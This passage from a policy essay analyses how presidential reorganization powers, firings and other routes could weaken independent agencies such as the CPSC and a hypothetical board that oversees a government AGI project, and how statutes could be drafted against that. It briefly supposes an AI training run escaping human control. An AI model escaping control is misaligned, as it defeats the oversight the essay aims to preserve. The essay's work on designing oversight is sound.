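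The legality of these delegations was doubtful. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the last two members of the labor board could not keep deciding cases under powers delegated when the board had more members. The CPSC's statute is worded differently, so Feldman's delegations might have survived a challenge. But a fixed quorum is supposed to ensure that several people agree before an agency acts, and here two people removed that safeguard. The FTC had needed to adopt a lenient quorum rule to get the same freedom.

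#### The attempt to move it into HHS

A draft plan to move the CPSC into HHS leaked in April 2025, before the firings. Soon after the firings, the agency's formal budget request for fiscal 2026 asked Congress to transfer the commission's functions to HHS, where an assistant secretary would replace the commissioners, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts* (2025). HHS staff would take over some of the administrative work. The proposed wording, which Product Safety Letter printed, made the change "contingent upon enactment of authorizing legislation".

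That phrase matters because it came from an administration with an unusually broad view of presidential power. It had fired commissioners despite a 90-year-old precedent, yet it did not claim it could transfer their functions to a secretary.

The commission's position changed with its membership. A letter from the National Consumers League (2025), an advocacy group, indicates that in June 2025, during the few weeks when the three Democrats were back, the commission withdrew the request and asked to remain a standalone agency. Once the Democrats were gone again and Feldman was in sole charge, the agency renewed the proposal in its fiscal 2027 budget request. By law, the chairman may not submit a budget request without the commission's prior approval. Product Safety Letter noted that there was no commission to give that approval, and Feldman's delegations did not mention budgets.

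| Fiscal year | Funding | Staff | Where the functions would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, approved | About $151 million | 534 | CPSC |
| 2026, requested | $135 million | 459 | HHS |
| 2026, enacted | $150,975,000 | No figure given | CPSC |
| 2027, requested | $135 million | 459 | HHS |

Congress ignored the proposal for 2026. The explanatory statement for the spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists the CPSC among the independent agencies, gives it about $16 million more than the administration wanted, and does not mention a transfer in its entry. Congress was willing to control the agency itself, however, and the same entry forbids it to ban gas stoves. The CPSC still seems to have shrunk. When it asked for 459 staff again in April 2026, Product Safety Letter noted that this would involve no further reduction,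 which suggests that the 14 percent staff cut had already happened without the planned budget cut.

#### Would HHS do the job worse?

In May 2026 the National Consumers League (2026) and well over a hundred other groups wrote to Congress opposing the move. They expected product safety to be a low priority at HHS, which already runs Medicare, Medicaid, drug regulation and much else. The secretary could also delay or rewrite the agency's rules and recalls. The groups argued that HHS has no legal power to set product standards or oversee recalls, so any attempt to transfer the work by executive action would leave a gap in which unsafe goods could be sold freely.

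The worry about priorities is the best of these, and it has precedent. Shipping regulation got little attention inside the Commerce Department in the 1950s, even though the law protected the regulators from interference. The warning about a legal gap is right if the administration acts alone, but Congress could avoid the gap with a clause keeping existing standards in force. The letter also credits the CPSC with helping to cut child poisonings by 80 percent between 1972 and 2020. The agency's standards may deserve that credit, but this is little evidence about independence, because the same standards might have worked under a secretary willing to write them.

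Sharing lawyers, accountants and computer systems with a big department would presumably save some money, as supporters of the merger argue. The administration's $16 million figure is not a good measure of those savings, because the request combined the merger with a staff cut.

#### One party's commission

In August and September 2026 two new commissioners, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, joined Feldman. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced that the agency had a quorum again, and Feldman spoke of record enforcement results. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reported that some former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever. Both could be true for a while if the agency brought more cases but had fewer people working on new standards.

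NJTODAY.NEWS's *Consumer groups urge Senate panel to scrutinize Feldman nomination* (2026) reports that Trump had nominated only members of his party since the firings. Feldman's nomination was before the Senate Commerce Committee that December. The three Republicans fill their party's quota, and the other two seats are empty.

The CPSC's transfer to HHS had still not happened. The House Appropriations Committee's funding bill for 2027 would cut the CPSC's resources, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. The Senate had not begun formal work on its own bills by late summer, and American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report* predicted a temporary measure, which would normally continue the previous year's funding. Congress therefore protected the CPSC's functions largely by not acting, but this did not protect its members or staff, because the president could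 fire members and the agency could cut staff without a vote in Congress.

### The Reorganizing Government Act

In February 2025 House Republicans introduced a bill that would have made a transfer like this one much easier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025) would revive the expired reorganization authority and remove most of the provisions that protected commissions from it.

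| Subject | Authority as it stood in 1984 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulatory agencies | No plan may abolish, transfer or merge them | Plans may do all three |
| Cabinet departments | No plan may abolish, transfer or merge them | Plans may do all three |
| Enforcement functions and programs set up by statute | No plan may abolish them | Plans may abolish them |
| Federal staff and spending | No limit on increases | No net increase in either |
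| New powers | A plan cannot create them | Same |
| Approval | Fast-track joint resolution | Same |
| Last day to submit a plan | December 31, 1984 | December 31, 2026 |

Under this bill, Trump could have sent Congress a plan to abolish the CPSC and give its functions to HHS. Another plan could have closed the Education Department, which no earlier version of the authority would have allowed. Either plan could have passed the Senate with 51 votes because senators could not have filibustered it.

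A plan could also have abolished a function, such as the CPSC's power to seek penalties from companies that hide defects. This would in effect have repealed part of a statute through a vote on a text that members of Congress could not amend.

FERC and the Surface Transportation Board would lose a protection that Congress had given them individually. The clauses that put them under the ban on absorption would remain in law but have no effect, because the ban itself would be gone.

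The bill is loosely drafted in places. It would add amending regulations and eliminating burdensome ones to the purposes of the authority, but the list of what a plan may contain does not include amending a regulation. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing plans to create new departments, because the bill deletes the sentence that forbids this. But the bill also rewrites another limit to bar plans from creating a "new executive department" outside the existing departments and independent agencies, and it defines "executive department" to include practically any agency. A president who tried to create a department by plan could expect a dispute over whether the law allowed it.

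The ban on a net increase in staff or spending is vague too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define either measure or say who would check it. The White House could forecast that a plan would save money while the Congressional Budget Office forecast that it would raise spending.

#### The arguments

Supporters of reviving the authority have usually argued that Congress is bad at reorganizing agencies. When President Obama asked for a similar power in 2012, he argued that committees protect their jurisdictions, lobbyists protect the arrangements they know how to exploit, and "it's always easier to add than subtract in Washington". Supporters can also point out that Congress would still make the final decision. The Congressional Budget Office noted in *H.R. 1295, Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* that any plan would depend on later legislation.

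The events of 2025 provide another argument for the bill. A president who uses reorganization authority has to publish a plan, explain it and win two votes, while a president without it can do what Trump did and cut agencies through layoff plans that the unions were still trying to read a year later. Some of the changes at the Education Department might have been better made through a plan that Congress could reject. But the argument holds only if a president who loses the vote then leaves the agency alone, and the bill has no provision to make him do so.

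Opponents reply that Congress can reorganize agencies when it wants to. The Congressional Research Service cites as examples that Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and replaced the government's overseas investment agency with a new one. Congressional committees hear from the people a change would affect, and a reorganization that takes account of them may last longer. On commissions, opponents can quote the Senate committee that wrote the 1977 ban. It reasoned that Congress had deliberately made these agencies independent because their work was sensitive, and that only "regular legislation" should abolish them.

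The efficiency argument seems fairly strong for ordinary agencies, where overlapping offices are a nuisance, but it is not a reason for the bill to cover commissions. Supporters could have left the commissions' protection alone, as Obama apparently did, and kept nearly all the savings they hoped for.

#### Its prospects

The House Oversight Committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 20 on March 25, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025). All twenty sponsors were Republicans. The committee did not formally report the bill until January 27, 2026, when it went onto the Union Calendar, the list of bills waiting for a vote by the full House. It was still on the calendar in June 2026. A companion bill went to a Senate committee in February 2025.

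By December 2026 the bill had almost no practical value. A president would have to submit every plan by December 31, and the Congress that would have to vote on it ends on January 3, 2027, but the fast-track procedure allows 75 days for committee consideration alone. Reagan also had too little time to use reorganization authority in 1984.

Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so supporters will have to introduce a new one, with a later deadline, in the Congress elected in November 2026. A House majority hostile to Trump would have no reason to grant him the authority. A friendly majority could pass the bill, but senators could still filibuster it, because the fast track that lets reorganization plans pass with 51 votes would not apply to the bill that creates it. Supporters would therefore need 60 votes in the Senate, where neither party has held that many seats since 2010.

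## Whether reorganization could undo an AGI board's independence

Congress has not created an AGI board, but lawmakers and researchers have proposed several bodies that would do part of the work of one. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) proposed that AI developers get licenses from an "independent oversight body". Leaders of AI companies repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). The senators' framework was a short outline, not a bill, and it did not specify how long the body's members would serve or who could remove them. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

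California's SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A president could not have reorganized the board, but the board could not have halted a federal project, because states may not regulate the federal government's own operations.

### The regulators in the 2026 bills

The three main AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the current version of the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Two House Democrats and a Republican are drafting the SAFE AI Act, which would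 add civil penalties and leave states free to go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | The government's main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Blocks dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
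| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approves each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, blocks release and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

An earlier version of Trahan's bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* of July 2026, illustrates how much control a secretary could have. It gave the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would have appointed without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the difference to a quirk of naming, because a previous draft had given the job to a center director whom the secretary also appointed. The secretary could presumably have dismissed the under secretary too,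 because the Supreme Court has held since *Ex parte Hennen* (1839) that whoever appoints an officer can remove the officer unless a law provides otherwise.

The Under Secretary would have set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and licensed outside auditors. The Under Secretary could also have raised the bill's thresholds for coverage by regulation, including the requirement that a model's training take more than 10^26 computing operations. A secretary who disliked the law could therefore have tried to narrow its coverage without a reorganization plan, although the bill tied the thresholds to catastrophic risk and required public comment.

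The July bill would also have done little about an AGI project run by the government, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

### A board for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the fullest proposal for overseeing a government-controlled AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should bring AGI development under its direct control, but considers how to make it safer if that happens. One of her seven safety features is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would create by statute.

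The project would need this board's approval to train a large model at a new level of computing power, or to use a model internally for certain kinds of research. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Going ahead would require a supermajority vote. The checkpoints could come before and after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more data or systems. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

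Hastings-Woodhouse takes the AGI board's membership rules from two nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons facilities, has up to five members, no more than three from one party. Members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the president. But the department can reject the safety board's recommendations, so she uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as her model for binding power.

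Under her proposal, the president would have a separate power to stop training immediately, so the board matters mainly when a president wants to continue. She describes how to choose the board's members but not what happens if a president fires them or transfers their powers. She wrote nine months before *Slaughter*.

### A hypothetical board

Suppose Congress created the following board outside any department. Unlike with Hastings-Woodhouse's board, the project could train models without this board's approval, unless the board voted to stop it.

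- Seven members serve seven-year terms, with one term ending each year. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.
- No more than four can belong to one party, and four make a quorum.
- The statute lets the president remove a member only for neglect of duty or similar causes.
- A majority vote can halt any training run in the AGI project, which the Department of Energy runs.
- The board defines the dangerous capabilities that trigger a review, inspects data centers and can demand test results.

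Without firing anyone, a president could fill four seats in a four-year term and would have a majority of his own appointees only in the last year. He could gain control of the board sooner in several other ways.

| Route | Who must agree | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Plan under the 1984 rules, if the board is an "independent regulatory agency" | President and a majority of each house | The board and at least one function, but perhaps not the power to halt |
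| Plan under the 1984 rules, if it is not | President and a majority of each house | Possibly nothing |
| Plan under the Reorganizing Government Act | President and a majority of each house | Possibly nothing, and the power to halt could disappear altogether |
| Executive order | President | The legal power to halt, with less money and information behind it |
| Firing members or leaving seats empty | President | Every function on paper, but probably no halt that the president opposes |
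| Secretary's internal powers, if the board sits in a department without special protection | Secretary | The members' votes, but not control of staff or budget |
| Ordinary statute | Both houses, usually with 60 senators, and the president | Whatever Congress chooses |

### Reorganization plans

If Congress revived the expired 1984 rules unchanged, the president could send it a plan to move all the board's functions to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary would then decide whether to stop the Energy Department's own project. Section 905 of Title 5 would forbid the transfer if the board were an "independent regulatory agency", but the law never defines that term.

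The board is clearly independent but less clearly regulatory, because it would oversee one federal project and no private companies. The closest precedent, the Civil Service Commission, is unfavorable. It also made binding rules for other parts of the government, but President Carter divided it by reorganization plan in 1978, when the ban on absorbing regulatory agencies was already in force. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal forms and surveys, has its own list of independent regulatory agencies. That list includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but not the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the existing body most like the proposed board.

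On the other side, the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 makes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for licensing some of the Energy Department's own facilities, such as stores for high-level radioactive waste. That is plainly regulation, even though the licensee is part of the government. A court might accept the comparison with the board, but if the board's statute did not address the point, the president's lawyers would probably have the better argument. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the statute, as it did for FERC.

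Even then, the ban would stop only a transfer of all the board's functions. The president could have three plans before Congress at once, each on a single subject:

1. One gives the Secretary of Energy the power to define dangerous capabilities.
2. Another gives inspections and test results to the department's safety office.
3. A third lets the project's director decide which training runs the board may review.

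The board would still have seven members and the legal power to halt training, but it would have to use the department's definition of danger, rely on the department's tests and wait for the department to refer a case. After 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to apply the EPA's radiation limits. Losing the inspections would probably do the most damage, because members cannot vote to stop a danger they don't know about.

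The ban may also be weaker than it looks. Under the 1984 rules, a plan takes effect only through a joint resolution that the president signs, so a court could well treat the approval of a plan that broke section 905 as a new statute overriding the ban. The ban would then mainly give opponents an argument in the debate.

For the next two years, the approval vote would protect the board better than the ban. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, President Trump would need more than 40 House Democrats and six Senate Democrats to pass a plan, even with the vice president breaking a tie. A Democratic president with the same Congress could pass a plan without any Republican votes, but would need four Republican senators to end a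 filibuster on an ordinary bill.

Under the Reorganizing Government Act, it would not matter whether the board is regulatory, because a reorganization plan could abolish or absorb any agency. A single plan could close the board and either transfer the power to halt to the Secretary of Energy or abolish that power. The bill is about to expire, so the danger is a successor with the same wording.

### Orders, money and secrets

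An executive order could not transfer the board's power to halt training runs, because a statute gives the board that power. But since 2025, White House review of rules has covered independent agencies as well as ordinary ones, so the White House could delay a rule defining dangerous capabilities. It could not use this review to delay an order halting a single training run, because such an order is a decision in a particular case, not a rule.

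Trump's order would affect individual cases in other ways. If the statute let the board halt a run that posed an "unreasonable risk", the attorney general could interpret those words narrowly, and the board's staff could not depart from that interpretation without permission. The budget director could try to block spending on inspections, as far as other laws allowed.

Secrecy would give a president more control over this board than over the FTC. An AGI project would hold highly classified information, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court said that the power to control access to such information comes from the president's role as commander in chief. A president who suspended the members' security clearances would leave them in office without access to the project's classified information. Congress could write a right of access into the statute, but courts have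 been reluctant to second-guess decisions about clearances.

A president might also move the project instead of the board. If the statute covered only "the Department of Energy's AGI project", the president could move the next training run to the Department of Defense, provided Defense could lawfully fund it. The board would keep all its powers, but they would not cover the new run. The statute should therefore cover any federal training run above a certain size, whoever conducts it.

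### Firing members and leaving seats empty

The board's removal protection would probably not survive a challenge. The board's best argument is that the test in *Slaughter* refers to agencies that act against private parties, and this board would act only against a federal project. But the power to stop an executive department's work is hard to describe as anything but executive, and the project's military importance would make judges more protective of the president. The exception in *Cook* depended on the early national banks, and AGI has no obvious counterpart from the founding period.

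The argument would also be awkward for the board's lawyers. They would defend the members' removal protection by stressing that the board regulates no private company, but they would want to call it a regulator to keep its functions out of a reorganization plan.

The hypothetical board has a serious design flaw if the president can fire its members, because he could use that power to keep it from halting training. If four of the seven members belong to his party, he could fire the other three, leaving a quorum that could choose not to halt anything. If he fired four members, the board would have no quorum and could not halt anything.

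Hastings-Woodhouse's design avoids this because training needs the board's approval. Suppose approval takes five of seven votes and no party may hold more than four seats. If the president fired the other party's three members, only the four from his own party would remain, so the project would have to stop until the Senate confirmed a fifth member from outside his party. The project would also have to stop if the board were empty.

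The president could not avoid Senate confirmation by naming acting board members. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents fill many posts with acting officials, does not apply to members of boards that govern independent establishments. Congress had to exclude FERC and the Surface Transportation Board by name because both sat inside departments, and it would have to do the same for an AGI board inside a department.

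However, a five-vote rule would be harmful if it applied to halting a training run, because three members could then keep a dangerous run going. Supermajority rules favor whichever side benefits from inaction. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to approve the use of a new model or to resume training after a pause, and a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse.

### A board inside a department

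Congress might put the board in the Energy Department so that it could share the department's offices, computers and security staff. Without special protection, the secretary would control the board's budget, hiring and probably its lawyers. A clause like FERC's, which bars the department from supervising members or staff, would prevent much of this.

The clause would be harder to uphold than it is at FERC. The energy secretary may care about the power and gas companies that FERC regulates but does not run them, whereas this secretary would run the project that the board was supposed to stop and control the building and network that held the evidence. FERC's clause also does not bind the president, so a secretary who could not give the board orders could ask the president to replace its members. Putting the board in a different department from the project, or in none, would be safer.

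### Drafting against reorganization

Exempting an AGI board by name is the most direct defense against a reorganization plan, but the exemption should be worded to cover individual functions. The 1939 act protected "all or any of the functions" of the agencies on its list, which would have stopped all three partial transfers. The board's statute should also contain the whole exemption, rather than rely on the general ban in Title 5 as FERC's statute does. Then, even if Congress revived the plan procedure, the president could not use it on the board unless Congress also overrode the exemption.

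Congress could explicitly reserve functions to the board, for example by providing that "only the Board, by recorded vote" may approve a training run. It could also forbid members to delegate that vote, so that two of them could not hand everything to one, as happened at the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2025. Such wording would defeat an executive order or a secretary's internal memo, but not a reorganization plan.

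Such a plan would also end the board's quorum, supermajority and party rules, but Congress could preserve some safeguards by attaching duties to the decision rather than to the board. For example, if the law barred federal training runs above a certain size until 30 days after Congress received the safety case, a secretary who took over the approvals would also have to wait 30 days.

Congress could also forbid spending on any training run that the board had not approved. An approval rule alone would be harder to enforce against a government project than ordinary regulation is against a company. A company that thinks the FTC has overstepped can sue, but it is unclear who could sue if the Energy Department trained a model without asking the board. Members of Congress usually cannot, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), and the board might have to rely on the Justice Department, which conducts most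 agencies' lawsuits. A spending ban would give officials a personal reason to comply, because the Antideficiency Act makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available. However, the president's own Justice Department would have to be willing to prosecute violations.

Another defense is to divide the board's work. *Slaughter* left room for independent bodies that gather information for Congress, so Congress could assign inspections and testing to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under the 1984 rules, a reorganization plan cannot affect the GAO. The GAO could not order a project to halt, because Congress can remove its head and, under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), may not give executive power to an official it can remove. But a president who fired the whole board could not stop the GAO from reporting its findings, though he might contest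 its access to secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the GAO has the deep technical expertise to test a project's safety practices, so Congress would have to pay for that expertise.

A later Congress can undo every one of these defenses. A statute can declare that only an express repeal will change it, but the Supreme Court noted in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that later Congresses remain free to ignore such instructions. The defenses protect a board only because repealing them takes votes, and cutting a board's funding can take fewer votes than cutting its powers. In 2025 Congress used budget reconciliation, which senators cannot filibuster, to cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by nearly half. Only a constitutional amendment, like the one Michigan's voters adopted for their redistricting commission in 2018, would put the board beyond Congress's reach.

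The two-thirds vote needed to override a veto also makes such a board hard to create. If President Trump vetoed a bill to create one, the Democrats who take over Congress in January would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

### Outside auditors

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, concludes from *Slaughter* that AI regulation should rely more on private auditors, whose leaders a president cannot fire. Others had already argued for private auditors because government rules take years to write and civil service salaries make it hard to hire AI experts. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that backs the idea, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", as quoted by Capitol Releases.

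He has two events of 2026 in mind, both involving the AI company Anthropic. In February, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities. Courts have disagreed about the designation, and a federal appeals court upheld one version of it in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, which in practice forced it to withdraw them entirely. According to Anthropic, the order contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. Outside auditors who had tested the models could have told the public whether the concern was plausible.

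Private auditing is already spreading. Wilf-Townsend reports that in July Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A president can easily withdraw a White House requirement like this one.

The constitutional objection is that Congress may not give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, because the FCC made the final decisions. An auditor is therefore legally safest when a federal agency can overrule it, and since *Slaughter* the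 president can control that agency. Wilf-Townsend accepts this limit and does not claim that auditors would be fully independent of the government.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act illustrates how much independence might remain. The Under Secretary would license auditors and could revoke a license only on certain findings, for instance that an auditor's methods had become obsolete. A hostile official could apply that ground too broadly, since most methods of testing AI go out of date quickly. But the auditor could presumably challenge the finding in court, a remedy that a fired FTC commissioner now lacks.

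Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine, which is what most advocates mean by independence. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organizations asked for mandatory independent audits because, they wrote, AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. There is fairly strong evidence that payment from the companies they audit corrupts auditors. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Credit rating agencies, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, are the other familiar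 example of this conflict of interest.

The July bill barred developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, but a developer would still have hired and paid the firm that audited its compliance each year. That is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. It would be better to assign auditors randomly and pay them from a common fund.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a market of auditors is worth building. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The argument for independence is persuasive with respect to the companies, but much less so with respect to the president.

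Auditors would help less with a government AGI project than they might with private companies, because they would be contractors of the department they were auditing and would need security clearances from the same administration. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks it would be unwise to hand national security reviews to outsiders.

### The case for presidential control

Some people would consider a board that the president cannot overrule dangerous in itself. If an AGI project causes a disaster, or a rival country builds AGI first, voters will blame the president rather than seven experts they don't know. Congress accepted similar reasoning for the government's own nuclear programs when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

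Another argument is that the board's decisions would be partly political. Experts might estimate that a training run has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, but whether to accept that chance depends on what the country would gain and how close its rivals are. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report that distinguishes measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it. She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she concedes that there is no clear line between the two, since fear of falling behind can affect how much risk people tolerate.

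It is also unclear who the experts are. She notes that many machine learning researchers have not studied catastrophic risks, and that those who have disagree widely about their likelihood. A president could therefore fill the board with qualified people who shared his view, and a board that opposed him could not claim to represent a scientific consensus.

However, a president would be a poor judge of whether to stop a project that might greatly increase his own power. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could only refuse permission for a project, not start one or decide how to use its results. Because the president can also halt training, a run would go ahead only when both agreed. A board that was too cautious would cause delay. Someone who thinks a mistake could be irreversible should accept a good deal of delay, but someone who thinks a hostile government is a few months behind should accept very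 little.

Congress could instead let the president overrule the board openly. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sends its recommendations about severe or imminent threats to the president, who decides whether to accept them. An AGI statute could require a president who rejected the board's decision to give Congress written reasons before training resumed. This rule would have a better chance of surviving *Slaughter* because it leaves the president in charge. A determined president could still overrule the board, but would first have to take responsibility for the decision.
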